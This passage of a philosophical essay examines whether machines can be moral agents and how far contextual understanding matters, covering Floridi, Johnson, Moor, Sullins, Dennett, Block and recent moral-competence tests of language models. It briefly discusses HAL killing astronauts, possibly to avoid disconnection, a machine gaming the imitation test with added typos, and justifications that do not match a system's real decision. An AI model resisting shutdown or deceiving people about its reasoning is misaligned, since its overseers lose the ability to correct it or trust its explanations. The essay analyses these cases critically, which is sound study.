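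Suppose two filters each sort 1,000 messages and misfile 15, and the tolerance is 2%. The first lets 15 adverts into its owner's inbox. The second lets in 14 adverts and sends a hospital's message to the junk folder, where its owner does not see it. The message tells him that a donor kidney is available and that he must come in tonight. Both filters have an error rate of 1.5%, so both are within the tolerance, and the function gives them the same score.

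The obvious solution is to add the importance of each message as an observable, but the verdict then depends on a number that somebody has to choose. Suppose an advert in the inbox counts as 1 point, and a good filter may have no more than 20 points per 1,000 messages. The first filter has 15 points. The second has 14 points for the adverts, plus whatever someone assigns to the hospital's message. It is good if that message counts as 5 points, for a total of 19, but bad if it counts as 7, for a total of 21.

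Floridi acknowledges that people use ethical judgement to set the tolerance. They also have to decide which features to observe and how much weight to give them. To do this well, they need to know that a man can die if he misses a kidney transplant, while deleting an advert takes a second. The theory therefore still requires common sense, but from the people who design and assess the agent rather than from the agent itself. MedEthEx similarly relied on a doctor to judge whether a patient's refusal was autonomous.

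The designers cannot do all of this work in advance. Suppose they program the filter to treat every message from a hospital as urgent. It will then protect a newsletter about the hospital car park, but may still lose an email in which the man's sister writes, "They keep ringing you, please pick up." To identify the sister's email as more urgent, the filter would need contextual understanding, or at least something that serves the same function.

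Floridi could say that people do not set all their own standards either. A new nurse follows procedures that others wrote, and her managers decide how many mistakes are acceptable. But she can notice that a procedure is about to harm a patient and refuse to follow it, while a filter that can only keep its error rate below 2% cannot detect that the standard is bad.

None of this refutes the claim that the filter is a moral agent in Floridi's sense, because a bad filter is as much a moral agent as a good one. It only has to be capable of causing good or evil, which it can be without understanding its situation. Understanding matters when someone wants a filter that reliably does good, or wants to know whether a filter has done good.

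### Johnson on intending to act

Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), argues that computer systems are part of the moral world but can never be moral agents. She takes the following conditions for an action from the standard philosophical account:

1. The agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, including what she calls an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
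3. The agent's internal states cause what it does.
4. What it does has an effect on the world.
5. The effect is on a patient, someone whom it can help or harm.

She thinks computers meet all of these except the first. A program can switch off a life-support machine, for example, because of something that happened inside it, and the patient may die. But she thinks computers have no mental states, and that even if some of their internal states counted as mental, none would be an intention to act.

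To explain what an intention to act adds to belief and desire, Johnson imagines two men who both believe that a woman is about to do something terrible, want to stop her, and can see a gun. One picks it up and shoots her, and the other does not. They have the same beliefs and desires, but only the one who shoots forms the intention to act. Johnson thinks he does so freely, and that this freedom makes him a moral agent. She admits that the freedom is somewhat mysterious.

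Floridi might reply that a machine can also be non-deterministic. Johnson answers that we cannot know whether this non-determinism is like human freedom in the way that matters morally. That is a fair reason not to assume that machines are free, but it does not establish her conclusion that they never could be. If nobody knows what human freedom consists of, it is hard to be certain that no machine will ever have it.

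Floridi's better reply is that Johnson has described what responsibility requires. The man who fired the gun is to blame because he chose to, and Floridi agrees that a mail filter makes no such choice. He says only that the filter can be the source of something bad. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, think this leaves out too much. A program that screens job applicants may make decisions with serious moral consequences without understanding what justice or harm is. They would say that the program behaves in ways that matter morally but does not perform moral actions. The distinction is useful, but it will persuade only those who already agree that an action has to come from a mental state.

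### Whether designers are still responsible

Johnson also objects to considering a machine apart from the people who make and use it. Suppose a child steps on a landmine many years after a war and is killed. No one was operating the landmine, but someone designed it to explode under pressure, and soldiers put it in the field. None of them meant to kill this child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. Johnson thinks the same is true of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and learns better ways to infect them with a worm. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it does, but she thinks this only means that they took a risk by creating and releasing it.

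She concludes that levels of abstraction that leave out designers and users are irrelevant to whether computers are moral agents. She also thinks ignoring these people is dangerous, because the public may come to believe that technology develops by itself and that nobody can control it.

One could object that people learn from others too. If a child grows up to be a burglar, nobody thinks her parents and teachers are partly committing her burglaries. Johnson can reply that the parents did not make their daughter for a purpose, and that she can question what they taught her. The worm can improve its methods, but it cannot question whether it should infect computers. This reply is convincing for the programs Johnson describes, but it would be weaker for a machine that could question its own purpose.

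Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, examine what happens when a program can rewrite itself. They distinguish programs by whether the table that controls them can change, and compare what a user can observe with what a designer can. A simple mail filter, for example, might be unable to change its table of suspicious words. A user might take such a program for a moral agent, but its designer can see how it differs from a human being. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that it is not a moral agent and that the designer is fully responsible for what it does. Another program might be able to change its whole table, and to learn and have intentions in a sense suited to machines. They argue that its designer retains a strong moral responsibility for it even if it meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions.

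This conflicts with the theory less than it seems, because Floridi and Sanders do not say that an accountable program takes responsibility away from its designer. The real disagreement is about whether there is always someone to hold responsible. Floridi points out that large teams write most software, often with ready-made parts of uncertain origin, and that programs interact in ways nobody can foresee. He thinks this means there is no guarantee that every harm can be traced to particular people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes a similar argument by Andreas Matthias, who thinks there is a growing "responsibility gap". He argues that the less control people have over what a complex machine does, the less reasonable it is to hold those people responsible for it.

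*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* answers this argument well. If nobody can ever fairly be held responsible for certain artificial agents, that will be because people decided to trust certain learning algorithms and to release the agents without making anyone responsible for them. The company that sold the mail filter may have been unable to foresee that the filter would lose this particular message. But it could easily have foreseen that a filter that learns from its mistakes would sometimes lose something important, and it could have warned its customers to check their junk folders.

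Some harms may still be nobody's fault, because everyone took reasonable care. Floridi's theory has a modest advantage in such cases, since it lets people say that the filter caused something bad and that they ought to fix it, without finding a culprit. The risk is that a company's lawyers will call the filter "accountable" and most people will understand the word in its everyday sense.

### Reading the code

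According to Floridi's classification, Menace stops being an agent when one can see the beads, and a mail filter stops being one when its owner reads the code. If a company published the code for all its programs, it could turn thousands of moral agents into mere mechanisms without changing how any of them behaves. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri consider it a serious problem that moral agency depends on the chosen level.

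Floridi could reply that this makes the theory sound stranger than it is. Menace does play differently after a hundred games. "Menace is adaptable" is short for "Menace is adaptable at the level of a series of games", and that remains true after someone opens the boxes and looks inside. Similarly, a forest can look uniformly green from a plane while someone walking through it sees brown trunks.

This reply removes the appearance of magic, but one still has to choose a level before deciding whether to treat the filter as a moral agent. Floridi recommends the user's level for software whose code is hidden. The company's engineers, however, can read the code, so at their level the filter is not an agent. The filter would then be accountable at the level of the customers, who know least about why it lost the message, but not at the level of the engineers, who know most. It seems more sensible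 to give the engineers' view more weight.

But if we give more weight to detail, human beings may no longer count as agents either. Suppose scientists could observe every cell in a nurse's brain, and found that when she learns from a mistake, only the connections between her cells change, while her brain follows the same physical laws as before. At that level she would be in the same position as Menace with its boxes open. Floridi does not assume that science will ever be able to model people like this, but he requires a suitable level to be one at which human beings count as moral agents. This requirement is the best defence of his approach because it rules out levels so detailed that humans fail to qualify, but it does not determine which of the many remaining levels to use.

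Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, argues that no level of abstraction is the natural one, and that the level Floridi and Sanders use for H and W is too artificial and too simple to capture morality. That level was set up to record interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, so the machine predictably passed. Someone who wanted the opposite result could add an observable for whether the carer can explain why the patient's death matters, and H and W might then look very different.

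The definition of adaptability also poses a difficulty. Floridi says that if a system visibly stores its rules as part of its internal state, it may be adaptable simply because it is interactive and autonomous. The beads in Menace's boxes seem to be such a store, since they determine how likely it is to make each move. If so, Menace might still be an agent with its boxes open. Floridi could then avoid the problem of the published code, but he would have to give up his claim that Menace is an agent at only one of the three levels.

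### Whether the dispute is only about words

Himma and Floridi agree that the mail filter lost the message, that this was bad for its owner, and that it would be silly to blame the filter. Himma would say that the filter is therefore not a moral agent, while Floridi would say that it still is one. This can make their dispute look like a disagreement about how to use the term "moral agent."

Brey thinks technology's influence is better described by calling it a "moral factor" than a moral agent. A moral factor is anything in a network of people and things that has moral implications. The filter would be a moral factor in what happened to the man who needed a kidney, as would the company that sold the filter and perhaps the design of the junk folder. Brey's term draws attention to much the same harms as "moral agent" but is less likely to suggest that the filter deserves blame.

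Floridi thinks the wider use of "moral agent" has practical advantages. It discourages people from assigning blame at any cost because they feel some human must have done it, and makes it easier to discuss what artificial agents ought to do. He examines the code of ethics that the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, adopted for its members in 1992, and finds that 15 of its 16 principles would also make sense for software. His one doubt is about the duty to improve public understanding, which he thinks may be too much to ask of a human software engineer as well. In *Un-making artificial moral agents*, a response to the theory, Johnson and Miller (2008) credit Floridi and Sanders with drawing attention to the moral status of computer systems that perform tasks for people.

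But people can get all these advantages without using the word "agent". Engineers already write standards for bridges and brakes, and investigators can conclude that an accident was nobody's fault. Someone who calls the mail filter a moral factor can set the same tolerance, make the same repairs and ask the company the same questions.

At least part of the dispute is substantive. Floridi and Semler disagree about how much a being has to understand before it can do wrong. Floridi thinks that artificial agents can be sources of immoral action, and not just of harm. Semler's deontic agents can also do wrong without deserving blame, but they need intentions and moral concepts. On her view, the filter did nothing wrong when it lost the hospital's message, just as a postbox does nothing wrong if a letter gets stuck in it.

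## Whether the right behaviour is enough

A mail filter can meet Floridi and Sanders's three criteria without being able to tell a hospital's message from an advert. Other philosophers also judge machines by what they do, but they require a machine to respond to the morally important features of its situation, or at least to behave as if it did.

### Watches, cash machines and robots

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor (2009) ranks ethical agents by how much they can do. An *ethical impact agent* has good or bad effects on people, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has safety or honesty built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the customer's balance and hands out the right amount. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethical information in various situations, decide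 what to do, and find a reasonable answer when principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, intentional states and free will, as normal adults do.

Impact agents and implicit agents need almost no sensitivity to context. Moor imagines a program that compares dates using only the last two digits of the year. It works well until the end of 1999, then treats new dates as older than old ones because it cannot detect the change of century. A cash machine responds to the customer's balance, but it will still pay out a pensioner's savings when a swindler has sent her to withdraw them.

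Moor's definition of explicit agents, by contrast, includes sensitivity to context. He thinks they could act *from* ethical principles, and not merely in accordance with them, even if they weren't conscious. He argues that a chess program plays well without consciousness because it gets adequate information about the game and processes it well. But he admits that computers do less well in open, unpredictable surroundings than in closed ones like chess. He writes that ethics depends heavily on commonsense knowledge, and that computers' lack of it is probably the most serious objection to robot ethics. He replies that a robot might still do well enough in a limited set of situations, such as distributing aid after a hurricane.

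If an explicit agent malfunctioned, people could hold it causally responsible and repair it, but Moor does not claim that it would be responsible in the way people are. So only his full ethical agents are moral agents in the standard sense. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the weaker kinds are not agents at all. This is harder to accept for a robot that can weigh one duty against another than for the watch, which does no more than Himma's tree does when it grows leaves.

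In their 2008 book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen rate machines on two scales instead of sorting them into four kinds. One scale measures a machine's autonomy and the other its sensitivity to morally relevant facts. A hammer has neither. A child safety lock has no autonomy and a little sensitivity, which comes entirely from its designers. An autopilot has a great deal of autonomy and little sensitivity. The medical adviser MedEthEx is the other way round, since it considers harm, benefit and the patient's autonomy but cannot act by itself. Wallach and Allen say that the autopilot and MedEthEx have "functional morality", the capacity to assess and respond to moral challenges.

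With two scales, we can see that a machine can gain the power to act without becoming more sensitive to what matters. But the scales do not determine how much sensitivity a moral agent needs, and crediting MedEthEx with much of it is generous, because the program relies on a doctor's judgement. Functional morality may also fall short of understanding. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) considers machines that follow moral principles a remote prospect, and machines that understand those principles an even more remote one.

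### Three questions about a robot

In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins (2006) counts a robot as a moral agent, even if it is not a person, when it is significantly autonomous, its behaviour is intentional, and it is in a position of responsibility, all judged at a reasonable level of abstraction.

He interprets each question so that it is easy to answer yes. A robot is autonomous if nobody else is directly controlling it, which rules out remote-controlled surgical robots. Its behaviour is intentional if it is so complex that people have to explain it by an intention to do good or harm. The robot is in a position of responsibility if people can make sense of what it does only by assuming it has a duty to someone. The robot's belief that it has this duty can be "merely apparent".

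Sullins's example is a robot that does a nurse's job. How much it would have to understand depends on how hard it is to explain its behaviour without mentioning duties. We can easily explain a pill dispenser that beeps at eight every morning without mentioning them. But a robot nurse might hold back a pill because the patient has just been sick, let him sleep through lunch after a bad night, and ring his daughter when he refuses supper as well. An observer would find it hard to explain all this without mentioning what the patient needs and what the robot owes him. So for the answer to the third question to be yes, a robot needs either a good deal of contextual understanding or behaviour that looks just like it. Sullins accepts that no such machine existed when he was writing.

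One problem is that different observers need different assumptions to explain the same behaviour. A child may only be able to explain a robot vacuum cleaner by saying that it wants to find crumbs, whereas an engineer might explain even the robot nurse by referring to its code. Sullins relies on levels of abstraction to settle which explanation counts, so he faces the same difficulty as Floridi in choosing a level.

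Selmer Bringsjord thinks no robot could pass any fair version of this test. His laboratory's robot, PERI, either holds on to a globe, which represents doing something good, or drops it, which represents doing something bad. Its program determines which it does, or chance does if the programmers add a random factor, and Bringsjord argues that PERI has no free choice either way. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry shape people's choices too, so the argument would disqualify everyone. This is a fair reply about freedom, but PERI, unlike nearly all people, also doesn't understand that dropping the globe represents anything.

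*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* objects that machines would not seem fit to be held responsible even if they had the relevant control and knowledge, and that it is unclear what holding one responsible would mean in practice. Sullins points out that people already praise both a guide dog and its trainer. But undeserved praise for a dog harms nobody, while blaming a robot nurse for a patient's death might let the hospital escape blame. Sullins partly accounts for this by saying that people should treat less capable robots like guard dogs and give their owners and operators most of the praise or blame.

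### HAL in court

*Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 2020), first published in 1997, discusses HAL, the computer that runs the spaceship in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL kills four astronauts, and the only survivor disconnects it. Murder requires *mens rea*, or a guilty mind, which can consist of a purpose, a belief or negligence. Dennett notes that *mens rea* does not require feeling guilty, since courts convict cold-blooded murderers.

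Dennett thinks that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996, already had simple versions of beliefs and desires. People could predict and explain its moves by assuming that it had them, which made it what he calls an intentional system. But Deep Blue could not commit a crime, because nothing it could do on a chessboard would be wrong.

Dennett then imagines a grandmaster who ought to lose a game on purpose to save a life or keep a promise. If the grandmaster wins, people may blame him. For Deep Blue to deserve the same blame, it would have to know about lives and promises, and realise mid-game that one of them mattered more than winning. Dennett argues that it would also need higher-order intentional states, such as beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. These would allow it to notice when it kept thinking along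 the same lines. HAL seems to have such states, since it says it cannot rid itself of a suspicion about the mission.

HAL would also need to know about the world. Dennett would give it a human-like past so that it had "a necessary modicum of understanding or empathy about the human condition". He thinks a modicum is enough, because we hold people responsible even when they are too obtuse to imagine being in someone else's place.

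This is more sensitivity to context than Moor, Wallach and Allen, or Sullins explicitly require, and it affects Dennett's view of HAL's guilt as well as its status. He considers pleas a lawyer might make for a human defendant. The stress of the mission may have unbalanced HAL. Its training may have left it unable to respond to reasons, as if it had grown up in a cult. Or HAL may not have known that the astronauts could switch it on again. It could then have thought it was fighting for its life, and some of the blame might belong to the trainers who never told it. Dennett does not reach a firm verdict. Asking whether HAL misunderstood what disconnection meant makes sense only because HAL normally understands what is going on around it.

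### The moral Turing test

HAL shows how much it understands partly through conversation. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed testing machines this way with the moral Turing test. Judges read a human's and a machine's answers to moral questions, and the machine passes if they cannot tell which is which. A machine could fail this test by giving better answers than the human, so Allen and his colleagues also proposed a comparative version, in which the judges decide whose answers are more moral and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

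Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried modified versions of both tests on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. One act was robbing a passer-by at gunpoint for drug money. For each act, they paired the best student answer with one by GPT-4. They then showed the pairs to a broadly representative group of American adults and included 286 of them in the analysis.

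Before the participants knew that a machine had written any of the answers, they rated GPT-4's as better on almost every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the writer seemed. The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, and the participants identified it more often than chance. So GPT-4 passed the comparative test but failed the imitation test. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that it may have failed because its answers seemed too good.

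These results are weak evidence that GPT-4 understood context, because nobody could ask it a follow-up question or change the facts. Armed robbery is also a straightforward case, and the description already contained nearly everything that mattered. The student wrote that the robber had harmed an innocent man to feed his addiction, while GPT-4 mentioned the victim's right to safety and a cycle of addiction and harm. GPT-4's answer is more polished, but the student noticed much the same things. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) also had people compare answers by models and non-philosophers, and it asks whether scenarios that identify the relevant features in advance distort such comparisons.

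In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) studied whether people's agreement with a moral answer depends on who they think wrote it. They gave 60 scenarios to 30 people and to two versions of GPT-3.5, which was several years out of date when the study appeared. Another 153 people then read the answers, guessed whether a human or a machine had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. These readers received a small bonus for every correct guess.

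Participants correctly distinguished people's answers from the machine's 64% of the time with the older version and 71% of the time with the newer one. Their guesses were related to an answer's length, typing mistakes and use of words such as "I". A machine could probably do better at the imitation test by adding a few typos, but this would not improve its moral judgement.

People agreed more with the human answers when the scenario raised no moral question. They agreed more with the machine when the scenario involved harming someone directly, such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, though this preference was clear only for the newer version. Overall, they were less likely to agree with an answer if they believed a machine had written it, whether or not it had. The comparative test is therefore fair only if the judges neither know nor suspect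 which answers are the machine's.

### The argument from other minds

Suppose a machine passed a much harder test, in which people could question it for weeks and watch it act. One argument for counting it as a moral agent is that people have no better evidence about each other:

1. People judge whether other humans are moral agents by how they behave.
2. They have no other access to anyone else's mind.
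3. It would be unfair to demand more evidence from a machine than from a human.
4. Therefore, if a machine behaves as moral agents do, people should count it as one.

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, defends the first two premises. People do not usually wonder whether their colleagues are zombies, and he thinks that anyone who often did so would seem mad. Even a court deciding whether a murderer was responsible reconstructs what happened and considers how he appears, since it cannot look inside his mind for free will.

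The conclusion is ambiguous. Functionalists such as Floridi and Sanders take it to mean that moral agency consists in having the right observable features. Behdadi and Munthe contrast them with the philosopher Johansson, who allows that moral agency may require beliefs, desires and even consciousness. She concludes only that people should treat anything with the right observable features *as if* it had these mental states.

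The argument supports Johansson's conclusion much better than the functionalists'. A parent who cannot see an infection has to rely on a thermometer, but a high temperature is not an infection. If a boy holds the thermometer against a radiator to stay home from school, it shows a fever even though he is well. Similarly, behaviour could be the only evidence people have of moral understanding without being moral understanding itself.

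The third premise is also doubtful. Each of us knows that thought lies behind some of our own behaviour, and other people have similar brains and grew up in similar ways. A language model learned to produce the kind of text that people write, so it might sound thoughtful for a different reason. This is a reason to want more evidence from a machine than from a new colleague, though it does not justify ignoring what the machine does.

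### Block's lookup table

In a 1981 paper, the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that behaves intelligently without being intelligent. It holds typed conversations of up to, say, an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines that programmers have already written a sensible reply to everything a person might type at each point in every possible conversation. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the next line. He thinks the machine has no more intelligence than a toaster, and that all the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

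Such a table could also give moral advice. A woman might type that her elderly father wants to sell his house and move in with a new friend. The machine would display a question about whether he has been getting confused lately, because a programmer once thought that this would matter. If she had written that her father was a retired judge who did the crossword every morning, she would have got a different reply, from a different line of the table. The machine would pass the moral Turing test, and perhaps the comparative version too, without weighing anything or knowing what a house or a father is.

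If moral understanding consisted only in giving the right replies, Block's machine would have it, because its table contains a right reply for every case. The machine clearly lacks moral understanding, so that understanding must depend partly on how a being produces its replies. Gudmunsen's Moral Decision Machine, which copies recorded human decisions, raises a similar doubt. But it still has to work out which past situation is relevantly like the present one, whereas Block's machine only has to look up the exact case.

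Nobody could build the table, because it needs a reply for every way the conversation could go. If a person chooses from only 1,000 possible messages at each of 30 turns, her side of the conversation can go 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, ways. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett argues similarly that a man hidden inside the computer HAL could not work fast enough to produce its behaviour, and that typing in everything HAL knows would take hundreds of person-centuries. Dennett thought the only practical alternative was years of learning with a body. Language models learn from text, which casts doubt on the need for a body, but their makers did not write out the replies in advance either.

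Block replies that it does not matter whether anyone could build his machine. A definition of understanding as the right behaviour has to be correct for every conceivable machine, including those too large to build. This reply defeats the view that behaviour is all there is to moral understanding.

The size of the table does matter, however, when we judge whether an actual machine understands something. No actual machine can handle an unlimited range of new situations by looking them up, so one that handles them well must be using something they have in common, such as the fact that confused people are easy to cheat. That is at least part of understanding them. Success with new situations is therefore evidence of understanding, though not the same thing.

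The strength of this evidence depends on how many situations are tested and how new they are. A table with ten entries would have been enough to pass Aharoni and colleagues' comparative test. A language model may also have been trained on thousands of discussions about whether to tell a dying man the truth, and so could give a good answer without reasoning about the case. A machine could also use a crude rule, which takes less than either storing every answer or understanding the situation. For example, it might treat any situation involving a child as serious. This would usually work, but the machine would then rate a child's lost mitten as being as serious as a child's lost inhaler. To rule out these explanations, a tester has to invent cases that nobody has written about and change one fact at a time.

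### Whether history matters

Some philosophers think that the right behaviour and abilities would not be enough to make a machine responsible. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that even if a robot had every capacity that moral agency usually requires, the fact that it was engineered would undermine its autonomy. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who thinks a person's responsibility depends partly on how she came to be the way she is.

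Dennett, by contrast, imagines a machine whose programmers have given it false memories of a human life. It would have exactly the abilities and dispositions of someone who had really lived that life, so he thinks it should have the same moral standing.

An agent's history seems to matter in some cases. If scientists secretly replaced a kind woman's values overnight, and she woke up ruthless and cheated her neighbour, many people would hesitate to blame her, even if she understood exactly what she was doing. But the scientists took away values of her own, whereas Dennett's machine has never had any values besides its present ones. If it cheats its neighbour, knows what this will do to him, and could have responded to the reasons against it, it is hard to see why it should be excused because of when it was assembled.

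Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also look beyond behaviour. They argue that current AI systems are not even basic agents, because their goals come from their designers and training, which makes their goal-directedness more apparent than real. They count a bacterium as a basic agent, since it keeps adjusting to its surroundings in order to survive. But a bacterium did not choose its goal either, and natural selection can fix a goal as firmly as an engineer can. The source of a system's goals therefore cannot fully explain the difference. Formosa and colleagues do not rule out that a future system could have a limited form of moral agency without being conscious.

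### Checking how a machine decides

If understanding depends on how a machine produces its answers, researchers can try to examine that process directly. In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue that the moral Turing test is inadequate for evaluating autonomous systems because it is based on imitation, which leaves it open to deception and lets a machine pass with poor reasoning. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), which reports an experiment with the ordinary Turing test, describes that test as an exacting measure of a model's ability to deceive people.

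Arnold and Scheutz prefer what they call verification. Engineers would design a system to represent explicitly the norms behind its decisions and to let people see how it reached those decisions. If a robot nurse held back a pill, the hospital could find out which norm it had applied. Block's machine would fail verification because its table contains replies but no norms.

Moor suggests the simpler check of asking the machine to justify its decisions. He thinks this is better than comparing its decisions with people's, since people often disagree about ethics. But giving a justification is also behaviour, and a machine could give an excellent reason that had nothing to do with its decision, as people sometimes do when they explain why they hired a friend.

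Verification avoids this problem, but it works best when someone can write down a system's norms, and a short list of written norms will not cover every case. A cash machine is easy to verify because it does so little. A network trained on examples may detect an emergency that no programmer thought of, but an inspector may be unable to find the norm it applied. So the systems that are easiest to verify may be the least sensitive to context.

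### What place to give a machine

Coeckelbergh prefers to leave open what goes on inside a machine. He proposes that people may ascribe *virtual* responsibility to a being to the extent that it appears similar to them, as they already do with pets. Some ascriptions are better than others, because some people observe more carefully and reconstruct events better. He adds that virtual responsibility should lead at most to virtual blame and punishment.

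But a company can design a machine's appearance. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports an experiment with about 100 people, in which participants led to see more of a mind in an AI held it more responsible and the company less so. Both effects were small and barely reached statistical significance, even on a lenient test, so they need confirmation. If they are real, a company could reduce its share of the blame by giving its robot a name and a worried face. Coeckelbergh's rule against real blame would prevent this only if people could keep virtual blame separate from real blame.

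Behdadi and Munthe also think philosophers should stop arguing about which conditions a machine must meet to be a moral agent, and instead ask how far people should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding someone responsible. The answer could differ from one practice to another. A hospital might let a robot nurse decide when to wake the doctor and require it to account for its decisions at an inquiry, but not let it take the blame for a death. Moor similarly points out that a person may still want to choose her own dinner even if a robot is competent to choose it for her.

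The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* recommends designing military robots to be sensitive to the moral considerations in their field of operation and responsive to human criticism and blame. It argues that punishing such robots would not be absurd, even though they could not feel pain. Blaming a robot would have some point if the robot acted better afterwards. But its victims might want it to understand what it had done to them, and better behaviour would not show that it did.

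The practical question is often easier to answer than the question of what moral agency is, but understanding still matters to it. Asking a robot nurse to explain itself is pointless if it would give a plausible story about any decision, and so is accepting its apology if it would apologise for anything it was accused of. Before a hospital lets the robot decide when to wake the doctor, it has to know whether the robot can tell a patient who is asleep from one who has passed out, but not whether the robot is conscious.

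## What tests of language models show

A hospital could test whether a robot nurse can tell patients who are asleep from patients who have passed out by showing it both. Contextual understanding in general is harder to test, because nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. Most of the recent research is on language models, which researchers test by describing situations to them in writing.

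### What a test would have to show

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to let herself into her neighbour's flat with the key he gave her for watering his plants. She complains that the lift is broken again, that nobody has taken the bins out, and that his dog has been barking since yesterday morning. His car is outside, but he isn't answering the door. A sensible friend would realise from the barking and the parked car that he may have collapsed, and would tell her to go in.

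A model with contextual understanding would infer without a hint that the woman's neighbour may be lying injured. If she had written that she was afraid of this, she would have made the difficult inference for the model. Its advice should change if the neighbour texted her an hour ago to say that he has flu and wants to be left alone. But it should stay the same if the dog is a spaniel instead of a terrier, or if she asks whether it would be right to stay out.

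Testing only whether a model's advice stays the same when a question is reworded, or only whether it changes when relevant facts change, can be misleading. A model that always recommended respecting people's privacy would pass the first test. A model that changed its advice whenever anything changed would pass the second, because it would respond to a new fact such as a text message. Neither model would be much use to someone who had collapsed at home and needed help.

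In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) call for tests of roughly this kind. Co-author Joshua May explained their main distinction to the UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. A model shows moral performance if it gives morally appropriate answers, but moral competence only if it bases those answers on morally relevant considerations.

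A model may only be repeating discussions it was trained on, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Fluent answers make the problem worse, because people are used to inferring a mind from fluent language. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares this habit to seeing faces in clouds.

The roadmap therefore recommends new cases designed so that a model cannot simply guess the answer people expect. For example, a tester might describe a man who presses on an unconscious stranger's chest until her ribs crack. He is probably trying to restart her heart, although the description sounds like an assault.

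Haas and colleagues also want testers to vary the wording and format of each question, since models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice. They want testers to vary the facts too. Lying to your husband is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning his surprise party, while changing the day from Monday to Tuesday makes no difference.

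The last problem they raise is that morality varies between cultures, which better questions cannot fix. A test written in England might give a model credit for recommending a dozen roses for a Russian widow, although Russians customarily reserve even numbers of flowers for funerals. They suggest that researchers around the world may have to develop tests for their own cultures.

May does not think current models are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. Competence in his sense requires less than moral understanding, and Semler's rulebook follower would also have it.

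Tests of ordinary common sense have also tended to become too easy as language models improved. HellaSwag, a test from 2019, asks which of four sentences best continues a description of an everyday event. In one question, a dog is running around to avoid a bath, and the right answer is that the woman gets it wet and it runs away again. People scored over 95%, while the best models of the time scored under 50%. In 2023, GPT-4 scored about 95%. This suggests that GPT-4 had learned a good deal about everyday events, but the test had been public for years, so its questions may have been in the training data. Each question also contains almost nothing irrelevant, so a model could score very well and still miss an important detail among unimportant ones, such as barking in a neighbour's flat.

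### Finding what matters in a story

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object in *Beyond Verdicts* that most moral tests mainly check whether a model agrees with people about carefully prepared scenarios. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Lazar and others had already studied how much this preparation helps models. They tested six models released in 2024 or early 2025: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3.

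Each model read 12 short moral stories from published collections. For each story, it had to

- list the morally relevant features;
- divide 100 points among them according to their importance;
- explain why each feature mattered;
- reach an overall judgement;
- say what else it would be useful to know.

The researchers asked 22 people recruited online the same questions, then chose the best human answer to each story. Another 590 people judged which of two answers was better on each task.

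The researchers turned these comparisons into a score for each model, which they call β. A model with the same score as the human writers has a β of 0. The chance that a rater prefers the model's answer to the human one is

1 / (1 + e^(−β)).

GPT-4o did significantly better than people at finding the relevant features. Its β was 0.33, which means its answer would beat a person's about 58% of the time. Three other models also did significantly better than people on this task, and no model did significantly worse on any task.

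For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues used 12 stories that had never been published. They removed morally loaded words and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. They also asked professional moral philosophers to answer, and 586 people compared the results. This time three models did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant features. The table converts the scores for this task into the chance of beating the human answer:

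| Model | Published stories | New, cluttered stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at judging how important each feature was. But no model did significantly worse at explaining why features mattered or at reaching a clear conclusion. The models mainly had trouble noticing what mattered, as one would expect from the problem of relevance.

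The new stories differed from the published ones in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell what caused the change. The models may have read the published stories during training, or the moral language may have helped them find the relevant details. The raters also differed, with most in the first experiment living in North America and most in the second in Britain. A better comparison would use the same new story with and without the clutter.

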